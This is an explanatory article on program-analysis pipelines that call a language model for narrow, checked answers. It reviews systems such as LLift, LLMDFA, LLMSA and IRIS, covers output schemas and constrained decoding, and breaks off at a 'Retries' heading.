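# Calling a language model as a checked function inside a program-analysis pipeline

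## What it means to call a language model as a function in program analysis

Program analysis uses software to find out how other software can behave, for instance whether a program can crash or write outside its allocated memory. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, for this work. In one design, ordinary code runs the analysis and calls the model only to answer narrow questions, much as a program calls a function. The model receives a specified input and returns an answer in a specified form, and a separate procedure checks the answer before any later step relies on it.

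### Static analysis and its two kinds of mistake

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in *Static Program Analysis*, date its use in optimising compilers to the early 1960s. Bug-finding tools later took it up for questions such as whether every array access stays inside the array, or whether input from an untrusted user can reach the file system unchecked. A test run covers only the inputs that somebody tried, whereas a static analysis can cover all of them. A few lines of C are enough to show the difficulty:

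```c
int items[16];

int store(int n, int value) {    /* n arrives in a network request */
    if (!slot_ok(n)) return -1;
    items[n] = value;
    return 0;
}
```

The array has sixteen places, numbered 0 to 15, so the write is safe if `slot_ok` rejects every other number. Suppose it does, but the analyser has no access to its source or cannot work through a loop inside it. The analyser must then allow for any value of `n`, so it prints a false alarm, a warning about an error that cannot occur. Now suppose `slot_ok` tests only whether `n` is below 16. A request with `n = -1` passes the check, and the program writes outside the array. An analyser whose rules treat `slot_ok` as a full range check would print nothing and miss the bug.

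No tool can avoid both missed errors and false alarms on every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no procedure can correctly answer a nontrivial question about program behaviour for all programs, so designers have to choose which way their tool will err. An analysis is sound if it never declares an error impossible when some execution can cause it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that warned about every array access would have it. Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, compares such a tool to a bank that stops fraud by declining every payment, and writes that "false alarms kill an analyzer". People who must search for real bugs among many irrelevant warnings stop using the tool. Møller and Schwartzbach note that analysers for real languages often give up some soundness to gain precision and speed.

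Several standard techniques apply to the example. Taint analysis tracks data from an untrusted source to an operation where it could do harm, called the sink. In the example, it would follow `n` from the network request to the write. Abstract interpretation works through the program using descriptions of values, such as ranges, instead of actual values. With ranges, `n` starts as any integer and a correct test narrows it to 0–15, which shows that the write is safe for all requests. A constraint solver takes conditions written as formulas and searches for values that satisfy them together. Given 0 ≤ n ≤ 15 and "n < 0 or n > 15", it reports that no solution exists, so no request can cause the error. For the faulty `slot_ok`, the first condition is only n ≤ 15, and the solver can return n = −1, a value that triggers the bug.

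### The pattern as a loop

A bounded call is one request to a model for one narrow answer, with a stated input, a stated output form and a stated condition for acceptance. In outline it looks like this:

```python
def bounded_call(x):
    feedback = None
    for attempt in range(3):
        y = ask_model(x, feedback)
        ok, feedback = V(x, y)
        if ok:
            return y
    return DEFAULT
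```

The code builds the input `x`, calls the model to get `y` and runs the check `V`. It uses the answer if the check passes; otherwise it sends the reason for the failure back to the model and tries again, here up to three times. If no answer passes, the code uses a default, such as keeping a warning for a human to review. The pipeline is the fixed sequence of analysis steps around such calls, and ordinary code sets its order and branches.

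For the array example, `x` could be the source of `slot_ok` and `y` a pair of integers, `lo` and `hi`, between which every accepted `n` must lie. The check confirms that `y` is two integers, then uses a solver to search for an `n` outside that range that `slot_ok` would accept. If the solver finds one, such as −1, that number becomes the feedback for the next attempt. If it proves that none exists, the pipeline uses arithmetic to compare the range with the array bounds. A range that is far too wide would also pass the check, since every accepted `n` lies within it. This would be harmless because the comparison would fail and the warning would stay.

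A model can help even when a solver can verify the answer, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. If `slot_ok` contains a loop, an automatic tool may fail to find a suitable invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. If a model proposes one, the solver only has to confirm that it holds when the loop starts, that a single pass preserves it, and that it implies the range.

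The check can still accept a wrong answer (an accepted error) or reject a right one (a wrongful rejection). With the solver in place, an accepted error would require a fault in the solver or in the translation of the C code into formulas. If the check had tested only the answer's form, the pair (0, 15) would have passed for the faulty `slot_ok`, and a real bug would have been missing from the results. The loop is the same with either check, so the word "checked" means little without a description of what `V` does.

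### One question, asked in three ways

The most direct way to check whether the write to `items[n]` is safe is whole-artifact generation, in which a person gives the model the source file and asks for the finished bug report. A single reply then has to settle where `n` comes from, which values `slot_ok` allows, how large the array is, and whether some caller has already narrowed the value. In *Agentic Interpretation*, Mitchell and Wang (2026) consider such one-shot answers brittle. How well a model uses a fact in a long prompt depends on where the fact appears. The reply also doesn't record which claims had support and which stayed open, and a late finding can't reopen an earlier question. If the verdict "safe" is wrong, a reader can't tell from it which of the four judgments failed.

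An agent receives the goal and tools, such as a code search and a compiler, and chooses its own steps. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool, evaluates the result and repeats until it judges the task complete. On the array question, it might read `slot_ok`, write a test with `n = -1` and run it, which would be excellent evidence of a bug. It might also read `slot_ok`, accept it as correct and stop. A second run may take different steps.

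A pipeline finds every array write in the codebase and, for each one, extracts the guarding function, makes the bounded call, checks the answer and compares the numbers. These steps are fixed, so if `slot_ok` belongs to a library whose source is missing, the pipeline can only fall back to its default, while an agent could look for the documentation. Mitchell and Wang point to a class of questions like this, including whether an external parser is safe or whether a call respects an undocumented convention, where some of the evidence lies outside the code and no one has a verifier for the answer. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* similarly recommends predefined code paths for well-defined tasks and agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

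The difference is partly one of degree, because engineers can also check an agent's final output or run a test suite on a patch that a model wrote in one go. With a bounded call, they check a much smaller answer, and they do so before other steps build on it.

### A pattern without a settled name

The phrase "function calling" already has another meaning, which OpenAI's *Function calling* describes. A developer describes some functions to the model, and the model may reply with a request to use one, such as a weather lookup with "Paris" as its argument. The application then runs the function and sends back the result. In the pattern described here, the program calls the model as a function. The two can occur together, since a bounded call may allow the model to request a missing piece of source code before it answers.

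Two other names for this design require a check but leave open what decides the order of the steps. Mitchell and Wang call "generate-and-check" the dominant paradigm for language models in program analysis and verification. In this paradigm, a model proposes a formal object, such as an invariant or a proof step, and an external verifier accepts or rejects it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "propose-and-verify", but distinguishes its own system, EVIDENT, from the ordinary case because EVIDENT's model writes the program that the analyser examines.

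Software engineering terms instead emphasize the code that controls the model. Anthropic uses "workflow" for any system in which predefined code paths direct the models. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has experts write the workflow as source code and uses the model as a tool inside it. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes much the same approach and calls it "agentic programming". *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses "bounded tool call" for a runtime model request whose trigger and output schema the developers fixed in advance.

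"Agent" is also used inconsistently. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the word assume everyone shares their definition. Weber applies it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, which would make every bounded call an agent. Here, "agent" means only a model that chooses its own next steps and tools until it signals that the task is finished.

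### LLift, an early case

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) describes LLift, an early large-scale example that builds on UBITect, an existing analyser of the Linux kernel. UBITect looks for places where code reads a variable before anything has initialised it. Its fast first stage produced about 140,000 potential bugs. Its second stage, symbolic execution, follows individual paths through the code and tests whether each can occur, but it ran out of time or memory on nearly 40 per cent of the potential bugs. LLift put these undecided cases to GPT-4 in two separate conversations. In the first, the model identified the function that should initialise the variable and the condition under which the program goes on to use it. In the second, it stated whether that function always initialises the variable under that condition. In a typical case, the program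 uses four variables only when `sscanf`, a C function that reads values out of text, has returned at least 4, so all four must have values. GPT-4 returned its answers as JSON, a structured text format, and the code treated any answer weaker than "must initialise" as a potential bug. The model also reviewed its own answers against a list of rules, and LLift ran each case several times and took the majority result.

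LLift reported 26 bugs in a random sample of 1,000 undecided cases, 818 of which needed the model. Manual inspection confirmed 13 of the 26. Li and colleagues also examined 300 of the cases that LLift had dismissed and found no missed bugs. With LLift, a developer would have 26 reports to check instead of 818 cases.

They then took 40 cases from the same sample, 13 bugs and 27 non-bugs, and compared versions of the design. When simply asked to check the code for such bugs, the model found 2 of the 13 and correctly cleared 12 of the 27. The full design found all 13 and cleared 25. With separate conversations but no self-review step, it found only 6. The comparison probably overstates the full design's advantage, because the 13 bugs appear to be the same ones that LLift had already found in the larger sample. If so, the full design was very unlikely to miss them, and any reduced version could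 only do worse.

Even so, the self-review seems to have helped, which is hard to reconcile with two papers from 2023. *CRITIC* (2023) reports that models which correct themselves without outside feedback improve modestly or get worse, and *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for reasoning tasks. LLift's review may have helped because its prompt restated specific rules, which gave the model extra guidance. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) warns that if a system supplies helpful information only at the correction stage, some of the gain may come from that information, which the first prompt could have included.

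A more basic reason to prefer an outside check, such as a solver or a test run, is that it does not depend on the model's reading of the code. A model that misreads `slot_ok` when it answers is likely to misread it again when it reviews the answer, because the same model is working from the same text. Taking the majority answer from several runs removes random errors but not misreadings that the runs share. The early results concern models that are now old, and self-review has improved since. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) found it effective without external tools when the system samples many responses and compares them directly. Self-review is therefore a better filter than it was, but it still does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct, and an analysis needs that guarantee to rule an error out.

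### What advocates claim for the design

The first claimed benefit of having code control the steps is fewer errors. Qi and colleagues argue that a model in charge of the steps will eventually skip or repeat one, and that the risk compounds. If each choice of step is right with probability p, all k choices in a run are right with probability pᵏ, which is about 0.61 for p = 0.99 and k = 50. This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the run, but an agent that reads its own test results can often recover. Code prevents mistakes in the order of steps, but the model can still give wrong answers, which only the checks can catch. In Qiu and colleagues' travel-planning test, their code-defined workflow broke 11 constraints, while an earlier multi-agent system using the same model broke 275. The share of fully acceptable plans rose from 18 to only about 36 per cent.

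Advocates also expect failures to be easier to locate. Qi and colleagues note that a fault in a pipeline can be traced to the return value of one named call, whereas an agent leaves a transcript of perhaps fifty steps to search. In the array example, an engineer could look up the recorded range for `slot_ok` and see at once that it was wrong. But someone has to suspect the result first, because the pipeline gives no warning when it accepts an error.

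Someone who re-runs the pipeline may get a different answer from the model to the same question. Trooskens and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent between runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. But if the pipeline has stored `x` and `y`, anyone can repeat the check without the model.

The claim of lower cost transfers least directly to program analysis. Trooskens and colleagues report that their system used 57 times fewer tokens, the word fragments by which vendors bill, than a direct model call over 1,000 transactions. In that task, the model wrote the code once and was not called again, whereas a pipeline with bounded calls pays for each call and retry. LLift used about 7,000 tokens per potential bug, so the roughly 53,000 cases that UBITect left undecided would take about 370 million tokens at the same rate.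 The total depends heavily on how many questions the code can settle before it calls the model.

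## Choosing which steps to give the model

A pipeline should give the model only the steps that ordinary code cannot do. For example, when the pipeline checks whether the write to `items[n]` is safe, a parser can find the write and its guard, a graph traversal can follow `n` back through the callers, and a constraint solver can compare the possible values with the array bounds. Code can also keep the list of writes whose safety is still undecided. All of this takes little compute and works the same way on every run.

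A model can offer a plausible answer where a conventional analyser lacks the information it needs. If `slot_ok` comes from a library without source code, its name still suggests a range check, and a model can use that hint while a parser cannot. The model's training data may also have included the library's documentation or programs that use it, so the model may be able to predict behaviour that nobody has written down in a form an analyser can read. A model can also work on a half-finished file or an old project that no longer builds, which many analysers cannot do because they need a compiler's output. The way the designer divides the analysis determines how much depends on the model's answers.

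### Finding a division by zero in three steps

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMDFA*, divided the work in this way to track values through Java programs. Their system looks for flows from sources to sinks. For division by zero, a source is any value that may be zero and a sink is any divisor. A shortened version of their example contains three divisions:

```java
static int show(int a, int b) {
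    if (Math.abs(b) > 1)
        print(a / b);           // division 1: b cannot be 0 here
    return b;
}

static void run(String input) {
    int x = parseInt(input);    // the user may type 0
    int y = x / (x * x + 1);    // division 2: divisor is never 0
    int z = x;
    print(x / show(y, z));      // division 3: fails when x is 0
}
```

Only division 3 is a bug. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the original program and asked for the bugs directly, it also reported division 1, because it failed to account for the `if`, which rules out zero.

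To find sources and sinks, LLMDFA's model writes a short Python script that walks the syntax tree, the parser's record of a program's structure. The model does not read the program under analysis. For sinks, the script collects the second operand of every division. The engineers supply a description of what to look for and some example programs with the right answers marked. The pipeline runs the script on the examples and accepts it only if it finds every marked item and nothing else. Otherwise the model receives the list of mistakes and tries again. Most scripts passed on the first attempt, though one of Claude 3 Opus's needed 30 corrections. An accepted script then runs on any number of files without the model. Wang and colleagues also tried having the model pick out the sources itself, and it mistook `Integer.MIN_VALUE`, about minus two billion, for a possible zero.

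The next step summarises the data flow inside one function at a time. Code chooses pairs of values, and the model determines whether the second in each pair holds the same value as the first. In `run`, the argument `z` holds the value of `x`, but `x * x + 1` does not, which rules out division 2. In `show`, the parameter `b` reaches both a divisor and the return value. Code joins these results into chains. One runs from `x` through `z` and `b` to division 1, and another continues through the return value to division 3. The prompt includes worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, but the answer is not checked.

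Finally, the pipeline tests whether execution can follow each chain. A parser collects the branch conditions along the chain, the model writes a script that states them as formulas, and the constraint solver Z3 looks for values that satisfy them. For division 1, the formulas are b = 0 and |b| > 1. No number satisfies both, so the pipeline drops the chain. For division 3, b = 0 is consistent with skipping the `if`, so the pipeline reports a bug.

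The check on these solver scripts is weak because it tests only whether they run, not whether their formulas are right. If a script crashes, the model gets the error message and up to three chances to fix it. After that, the default is to ask the model directly whether the path is possible. With GPT-3.5, fewer than 1 per cent of the divide-by-zero scripts still failed after three corrections, but only 79 per cent stated the conditions correctly. In a typical error, |b| > 1 became "b > 1 and b < −1", which no number satisfies, instead of "b > 1 or b < −1". The verdict on division 1 is still right, but only by luck, since zero fails both versions. In a search for a bug that occurs when b is 5, the same script would rule out a real path and the analysis would miss the bug.

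Wang and colleagues tested LLMDFA on the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of small synthetic programs with known bugs. Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall is the share of real bugs that the system reports. With GPT-3.5, LLMDFA reached 74 per cent precision and 92 per cent recall on division by zero. On two kinds of injection bug, precision was 100 per cent for both, and recall was 92 per cent for one and 78 per cent for the other. Direct prompting, which gave the same model worked examples and then the whole program, scored on average 0.36 lower on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. On TaintBench, a set of 39 real Android malware applications, LLMDFA had 75 per cent precision and 61 per cent recall, compared with 43 and 25 per cent for direct prompting. These results are from 2024, and the models are now old.

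Some steps produced more errors than others. On division by zero, the extraction scripts made no mistakes, the function summaries had 91 per cent precision and 98 per cent recall, and the path test had 82 per cent precision and 99 per cent recall. Extraction scored perfectly partly because the researchers took the possible forms of sources and sinks from the benchmark's own comments. On TaintBench, most of the errors came from the function summaries, the step without a check. In one case, the model lost track of a value inside a function with a loop and a try-catch block.

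### Rules in code, facts from the model

Instead of fixing three steps in advance, a designer can let users write down the division themselves. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMSA*, did this with a restricted form of Datalog, a logic language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. A rule for cross-site scripting, in which a web page passes on untrusted text that a browser then runs as code, looks roughly like this:

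```
Bug(a, b)  ←  Source(a), TaintFlow(a, b), Sink(b)
```

Under the rule, values `a` and `b` form a bug if `a` is a source, `b` is a sink and tainted data flows from `a` to `b`. A parser fills in relations that depend only on the program's structure, such as which argument goes with which parameter or which condition guards an expression. The model fills in relations that depend on meaning, such as `TaintFlow`. Each relation covers one value or a pair of values, and each rule may contain at most one relation that the model fills in.

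The evaluator works out the other relations in a rule before it calls the model. When it reaches `TaintFlow`, it already has specific candidates for `a` and `b`, so the model only has to judge a single pair. The evaluator also stores every answer and reuses it instead of repeating the call, which avoided 30 to 83 per cent of calls, depending on the task.

Wang and colleagues then widened the questions to see what would happen. They kept GPT-3.5 and the rules, but gave the model only one value of each pair, or neither. The F1 scores were as follows:

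| Task | Neither value given | Only the second given | Only the first given | Both given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding two names for one object | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Path traversal bugs | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Division by zero | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

When the model had to list every pair, the analysis found nothing. The test programs were small and the model was weak even for 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. A step also doesn't always need both values. In program slicing, which finds the lines that affect a chosen value, LLMSA gave the model one value, asked what that value depended on, and still scored 0.88.

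LLMSA's full design had 99 per cent precision and 94 per cent recall on cross-site scripting, against 46 and 88 for direct prompting with the same model. On division by zero, LLMSA had only 55 per cent precision and 71 per cent recall. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to path conditions, which LLMSA leaves to the model and LLMDFA sends to a solver. Direct prompting with GPT-3.5 had only 1 and 3 per cent on the same task. With GPT-4, direct prompting rose to 57 and 57 and LLMSA to 92 and 97, so the stronger model did not remove the benefit of smaller questions. The gap was much narrower on 70 flows from TaintBench, where LLMSA with GPT-3.5 had 66 per cent precision and 79 per cent recall, and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had 62 and 70 when prompted directly.

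*POLYFLOW* (2026), which follows data through software written in several languages, divides programs along similar lines. It uses static analysis to track how functions and languages connect, and gives the model one function or one control-flow path at a time, only when the static analysis is not enough.

### What a wrong label does downstream

An established analyser may need only better information about the libraries a program uses. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024) note in *IRIS* that security analysers depend on specifications that people label by hand. In their system, the model labels a project's methods and parameters as possible taint sources or sinks. The pipeline inserts these labels into prepared queries for CodeQL, an analyser that treats source code as a database. CodeQL does all the tracing, and the model then reviews the paths that CodeQL reports.

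Tracing cannot correct either kind of wrong label. Suppose a method called `readHeader` returns text from the network. If the model fails to label it as a source, CodeQL starts no path there, so the output omits every bug that begins with `readHeader` and the later review cannot examine them. If the model instead labels a harmless method such as `getVersion` as a source, CodeQL follows its value to every sink it can reach, and one wrong label may produce dozens of false alarms.

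Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, reran IRIS, LLMDFA and several other systems on real projects. On 105 known Java vulnerabilities of four types, IRIS with GPT-4 found 43 and CodeQL found 17. With the much newer GPT-5.4, IRIS found 33, and its warnings fell from 801 to 443. IRIS uses the model both to label methods and to dismiss paths, so these totals do not show whether GPT-5.4 labelled fewer methods or dismissed more paths. On twelve current projects, where nobody knew the bugs in advance, about 98 per cent of the sampled warnings from IRIS with GPT-4 were false alarms. The coding agent Codex made most of these judgments, and it was right about 94 per cent of the time in a manual check of a sample across all the systems.

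In the rerun, LLMDFA with GPT-5.4 did far worse than on its own benchmarks, finding only 1 of 39 vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues attribute nearly all the misses to sources and sinks that did not match the methods the projects used. They trace the difference from IRIS to how each system collects candidates. In IRIS, code lists every method that a project imports or defines, and the model labels each one. LLMDFA's model works from a few examples and tends to propose candidates that resemble them. LLMDFA's extraction scripts had scored 100 per cent in 2024, when the examples covered every form in the test.

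Wrong labels were also the main source of false alarms. Li and colleagues classified 5,896 false alarms from conventional analysers and systems that use models, and found that 3,734 arose because a tool had assigned the wrong role to a point in the program. To measure the value of correct labels, they took 50 known memory leaks in C and C++ and gave four tools the right list of functions that allocate and free memory. CodeQL went from 3 leaks found to 28. RepoAudit, a model-based system, went from none to 24, and two agents went from 34 to 45 and from 40 to 48. Correct labels were not enough for CodeQL to find the other 22 leaks, largely because its built-in queries do not follow memory that a program stores in an object's field.

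### Three roles and their errors

In these systems, the model supplies an input to the analysis, writes a tool that runs without the model, or judges the analysis's output. The model can fail differently in each role. A system can also combine roles. IRIS, for example, uses one model for both labels and review.

A model that supplies inputs to the analyser can cause both missed bugs and false alarms, and a single wrong answer can affect many results. IRIS's labels, LLMSA's relations and LLMDFA's function summaries are all inputs of this kind. Using a model this way also weakens any guarantee the analyser had, because even a sound analyser's conclusion is only as reliable as the guess it relies on. This role makes most sense where the analyser would otherwise have no information.

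When the model writes a tool, its mistakes become systematic. An extraction script that misses the `%` operator will miss it in every file on every run. But an engineer can read and test the script before use, and one correction fixes every later result. KNighter, one of the systems in the rerun, has a model turn bug-fixing patches into checkers for the Clang Static Analyzer. Checkers built from 18 patches found none of the 110 known C and C++ vulnerabilities that Li and colleagues tried. In 13 of those cases the checker recognized the relevant functions, but its pattern, taken from a patch, was too narrow. On the Linux network drivers, the GPT-5.4 version produced 265 warnings, about 95 per cent of them false. Eighteen patches are few for such a broad test, but the result shows how a rule that fits its examples can fail on other code.

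Having the model write a tool can still be the better choice for bugs that labels describe poorly. *ARQ* (2026) contrasts systems that label sources and sinks with QLCoder, in which the model writes whole CodeQL queries for Java from records of published vulnerabilities. ARQ refines existing queries for C and C++ and tests them against small programs whose behaviour it has confirmed by running them. It targets errors involving how long memory stays valid and which pointers share it, which ordinary taint labels do not capture directly. In LLMDFA, the model writes a new solver script for each path, so a mistake affects only that path, but developers cannot test a script once and reuse it.

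A model that judges output receives only the warnings the analysis has reported, so it cannot recover a bug that the analysis missed. Wrongly accepting a warning leaves a false alarm in the list, which is no worse than before, but wrongly dismissing one removes a real bug. This role is comparatively easy to audit because every bug the model has lost is among the dismissed warnings, and people can check a sample of them, as LLift's developers did with 300 cases. The role suits an analyser that misses few bugs but warns too often.

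### Which sub-tasks models do well

Models that write code well can still make many mistakes in working out which functions call which, a basic step in most program analyses. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on this task in *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*. They ran 2,129 programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, most of them short, and recorded the calls that took place. The models then had to name those calls from the source code, with a prompt that identified which functions made any. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 82 per cent of the recorded calls, and 66 per cent of the calls it named were in the record. Its F1 was 73 per cent overall and 65 per cent on JavaScript.

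The precision figure can count valid answers as errors, because each program ran on a single set of inputs. If a function could call `inherit` in an `else` branch that the test run never entered, a model that listed the call was marked wrong, although a static analyser should include it because another input might reach it. Some other errors were matters of notation, such as naming a class where the benchmark expected its constructor or nothing at all. Training on 8,454 further examples raised the score of a very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, from 10 to 65 per cent, which suggests that unfamiliar conventions explain part of the low scores. The recall figure is harder to attribute to the benchmark's design, because the strongest model tested missed nearly one in five calls that definitely happened, in programs averaging about 40 to 60 lines. Stronger models have appeared since, but a parser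 can resolve a direct call exactly and with almost no computation. The model is worth trying on calls whose target depends on run-time values, where conventional tools also miss cases and disagree with one another.

Models seem to do better at judging the purpose of a single operation. In INFERROI, another system in the rerun, a model decides whether a statement acquires, releases or checks a resource such as an open file, and code explores the paths between these statements. With GPT-5.4, INFERROI found 33 of 50 known resource leaks, while CodeQL found 5. Its precision was only about 20 per cent, and on three current projects about 96 per cent of the sampled warnings from its GPT-4 version were false. These figures describe the whole system, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the model labels statements.

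Language models are weaker at following control flow. In the memory-leak experiment, RepoAudit had the correct list of functions and still missed 26 of 50 leaks. Li and colleagues found that RepoAudit's model often described paths incompletely or in a form that the next stage could not parse. Claude Code, an agent, missed a leak in the image-processing program ImageMagick because it relied on a later line that frees the memory, but the function returns before reaching that line. A graph search over the program's control flow would avoid that mistake.

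The files in which the two agents missed vulnerabilities also tended to be longer than those in which they found them. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, neither agent noticed the project's own function for allocating messages. IRIS and INFERROI were little affected by file size, which Li and colleagues attribute to the compact representations these systems get from conventional analysis. The same study found that moving the specialised systems to GPT-5.4 often improved precision but did little for recall, so a better model did not make up for candidates the pipeline never gave it.

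### A test for a narrow step

Before giving a step to the model, a designer can ask five questions:

1. Could code work out the answer exactly from what it already has? If so, the step does not need a model.
2. Can code list the candidates, so that each call concerns one named item or one pair?
3. Does the prompt contain everything a competent engineer would need in order to answer?
4. Is there only one judgment to make, with an answer as simple as a label, a yes or no, or a range?
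5. If the answer is wrong, will the result be a missed bug or a false alarm, and how many other results will it affect?

"Is the write to `items[n]` safe?" fails the fourth test because it contains several separate judgments. "Which values of `n` does `slot_ok` accept?" passes if the prompt includes the function's source and the analyser could not handle a loop inside it. An answer that gives too narrow a range could hide a real bug at every write that relies on `slot_ok`, so the pipeline needs a check that can catch this error. If the source is missing, the question fails the third test because the model has little more than the function's name to work from. The pipeline should then keep the warning whatever the model replies.

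## Specifying a call and keeping a record of it

Once a question is narrow enough for a model, an engineer has to write down what the model receives, which answers it may give, and what the pipeline does with each of them. Take the question "does this library method return attacker-controlled data?", which decides whether a taint analysis treats the method as a source. Suppose the method reads a header from a web request:

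```java
String readHeader(String name) {
    String line = cache.get(name);
    if (line == null)
        line = socket.readLine();    // text from the remote client
    return line.trim();
}
```

The full specification of the call could look like this:

```yaml
question: Can the value that readHeader returns contain text
          that a remote client chose?
input:
  - source of readHeader and of the functions it calls
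  - declarations of the fields it uses (cache, socket)
  - the library's documentation for readHeader
  - a list of functions known to read outside data
output:
  answer: yes | no | unsure
  line:   where outside data enters, or null
accept:
  yes:    the line exists and calls a function on the list
  no:     a flow analysis proves that no data from a function
          on the list can reach the returned value
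  unsure: never; use the default at once
retries:  at most 2, each with the reason for the rejection
default:  treat the returned value as attacker-controlled
          and mark it "unverified"
log:      input, every answer, every check result,
          all version numbers, final outcome
```

### The input, the answers and the acceptance condition

The input is a slice of the code that must contain whatever the answer depends on. A model can't tell from the body of `readHeader` alone whether `socket` connects to a remote client or to another process on the same machine, but the field declarations may show which. Text from outside the code can also help. AdaTaint, the system in *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025), uses documentation and commit history to propose sources and sinks.

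The schema includes "unsure" for cases where the slice does not contain enough information to answer the question. If it allowed only "yes" and "no", a model without the source of `socket.readLine` would have to guess, and the pipeline could not distinguish the guess from any other answer. When the model returns "unsure", the pipeline uses the default without retrying, because asking again with the same input adds no information. The "unsure" option prevents only some wrong answers, since a model can also be confident in a wrong answer.

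The acceptance condition is much stricter for "no" than for "yes". The pipeline accepts "no" only with a proof, because a wrong "no" would hide every bug that starts at `readHeader`. If the model accounts for the cache but not the socket and returns "no", the flow analysis finds the path from `socket.readLine` to the return statement and rejects the answer.

For a method this short, the flow analysis alone could have answered the question. The model becomes useful when a full analysis is too slow, because proving one claim can be much faster than working out every flow. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, apply this idea to the related question of how taint moves from a method's inputs to its outputs. In one example, a Go method that parses some data and writes to a log may run through thousands of statements, and a precise taint analysis can take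 minutes to summarise it. A model can guess within seconds that the data reaches only the log. The checker then lists the flows that must not exist if the guess is right, and tries to rule them out with quick tests, such as whether the method ever writes to the memory in question. On six large Go codebases, they generated 97 such summaries and proved them sound for 93 per cent of the methods they covered. With the summaries, the analysis proved nine security properties on which it had previously run out of time.

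### What a schema guarantees

A schema lists the fields of an answer, their types and their permitted values. The pipeline can check a reply against the schema after it arrives, or the model's provider can enforce the schema during generation, which is called constrained decoding. A model writes one token at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities, and constrained decoding removes every candidate that would break the schema. If the schema permits only "yes", "no" and "unsure" after `"answer":`, the model must write one of those, and the pipeline never has to interpret a reply such as "probably". The schema doesn't ensure that the answer is correct, so a wrong "no" about `readHeader` would still satisfy it.

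Trooskens and colleagues describe a health-insurance example in which a bounded call helps decide whether to approve a diabetes drug. The model reads a patient's notes and returns two yes-or-no values, for a diabetes diagnosis and for the failure of earlier treatment, and two numbers, for blood sugar and body mass index. The specification requires a body mass index between 10 and 100. The code allows three attempts, sends an implausible blood-sugar value to a human, and applies the coverage rules itself. But if the model wrongly reports a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, the code approves the drug, because "yes" is a valid value and no range test applies to it. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that schema validation cannot detect such errors and say these calls need monitoring in use.

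Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, measured how often well-formed answers are wrong. They ran GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, through six Python set-ups on five kinds of synthetic business task, for 5,400 runs in all. Overall, 68.4 per cent of the outputs matched their schema. A separate program then scored the content of each output against the known answer and flagged any that scored below 0.99 out of 1:

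| Task | Outputs that matched the schema | Of these, flagged for content |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a policy | 609 | 370 (61%) |
| Extracting fields from documents | 1,194 | 642 (54%) |
| Routing support requests | 551 | 175 (32%) |
| Writing database queries | 600 | 94 (16%) |
| Summarising reports | 737 | 9 (1%) |

The threshold is strict, so one wrong field on an invoice can trigger a flag, and no human had reviewed the flags. A current model would probably do better. The spread between tasks is more informative than any single rate because it shows that a team can't estimate how many answers are right from how many are valid. Shapiro and colleagues also cite work on small models in which strict schemas raised both the share of answers that were valid and the share that were valid but wrong.

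The differences between the six set-ups are harder to interpret. Three of them produced valid output almost every time and the other three in only 33 to 39 per cent of runs, although all used the same model. One of the weak set-ups, which called the provider's software directly, scored 100 per cent in a small pilot but exactly one third on three of the five tasks in the main run. Since every task instance ran three times, a technical fault that spoiled two of the three repeats would produce that figure. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the 68.4 per cent average is weak evidence of how often models break a schema.

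A check can also test less of the form than the later steps need. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned shift logs from industrial sites into structured summaries. All of its outputs were valid JSON, but none contained every required section with something in it. The engineers went through the output fields and found that more than half simply repeated a value from the input. They rebuilt the system in four passes:

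1. Code copies every field that already exists in the log, such as times and severity levels.
2. The model decides which section each log entry belongs in and fills in the fields that need judgment, giving the entry's identifier with each answer.
3. Code merges the two. If the model has also returned a copied field with a different value, the code keeps the original and logs the conflict.
4. The model links each conclusion in the summary to log entries that support it.

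The share of summaries with all required content rose to 47 per cent on 15 synthetic logs. Every remaining failure came from a shift in which the operator had recorded no system conditions. The engineers made the code write an entry in such cases, stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and the share rose to 73 and then 100 per cent. The final figure shows that the sections exist, which the code now ensures, but not that the model put entries in the right ones. The design still applies to program analysis. In the `readHeader` call, the pipeline already has the method's name, file and version, so the output schema leaves them out and the model cannot copy them wrongly.

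### Retries

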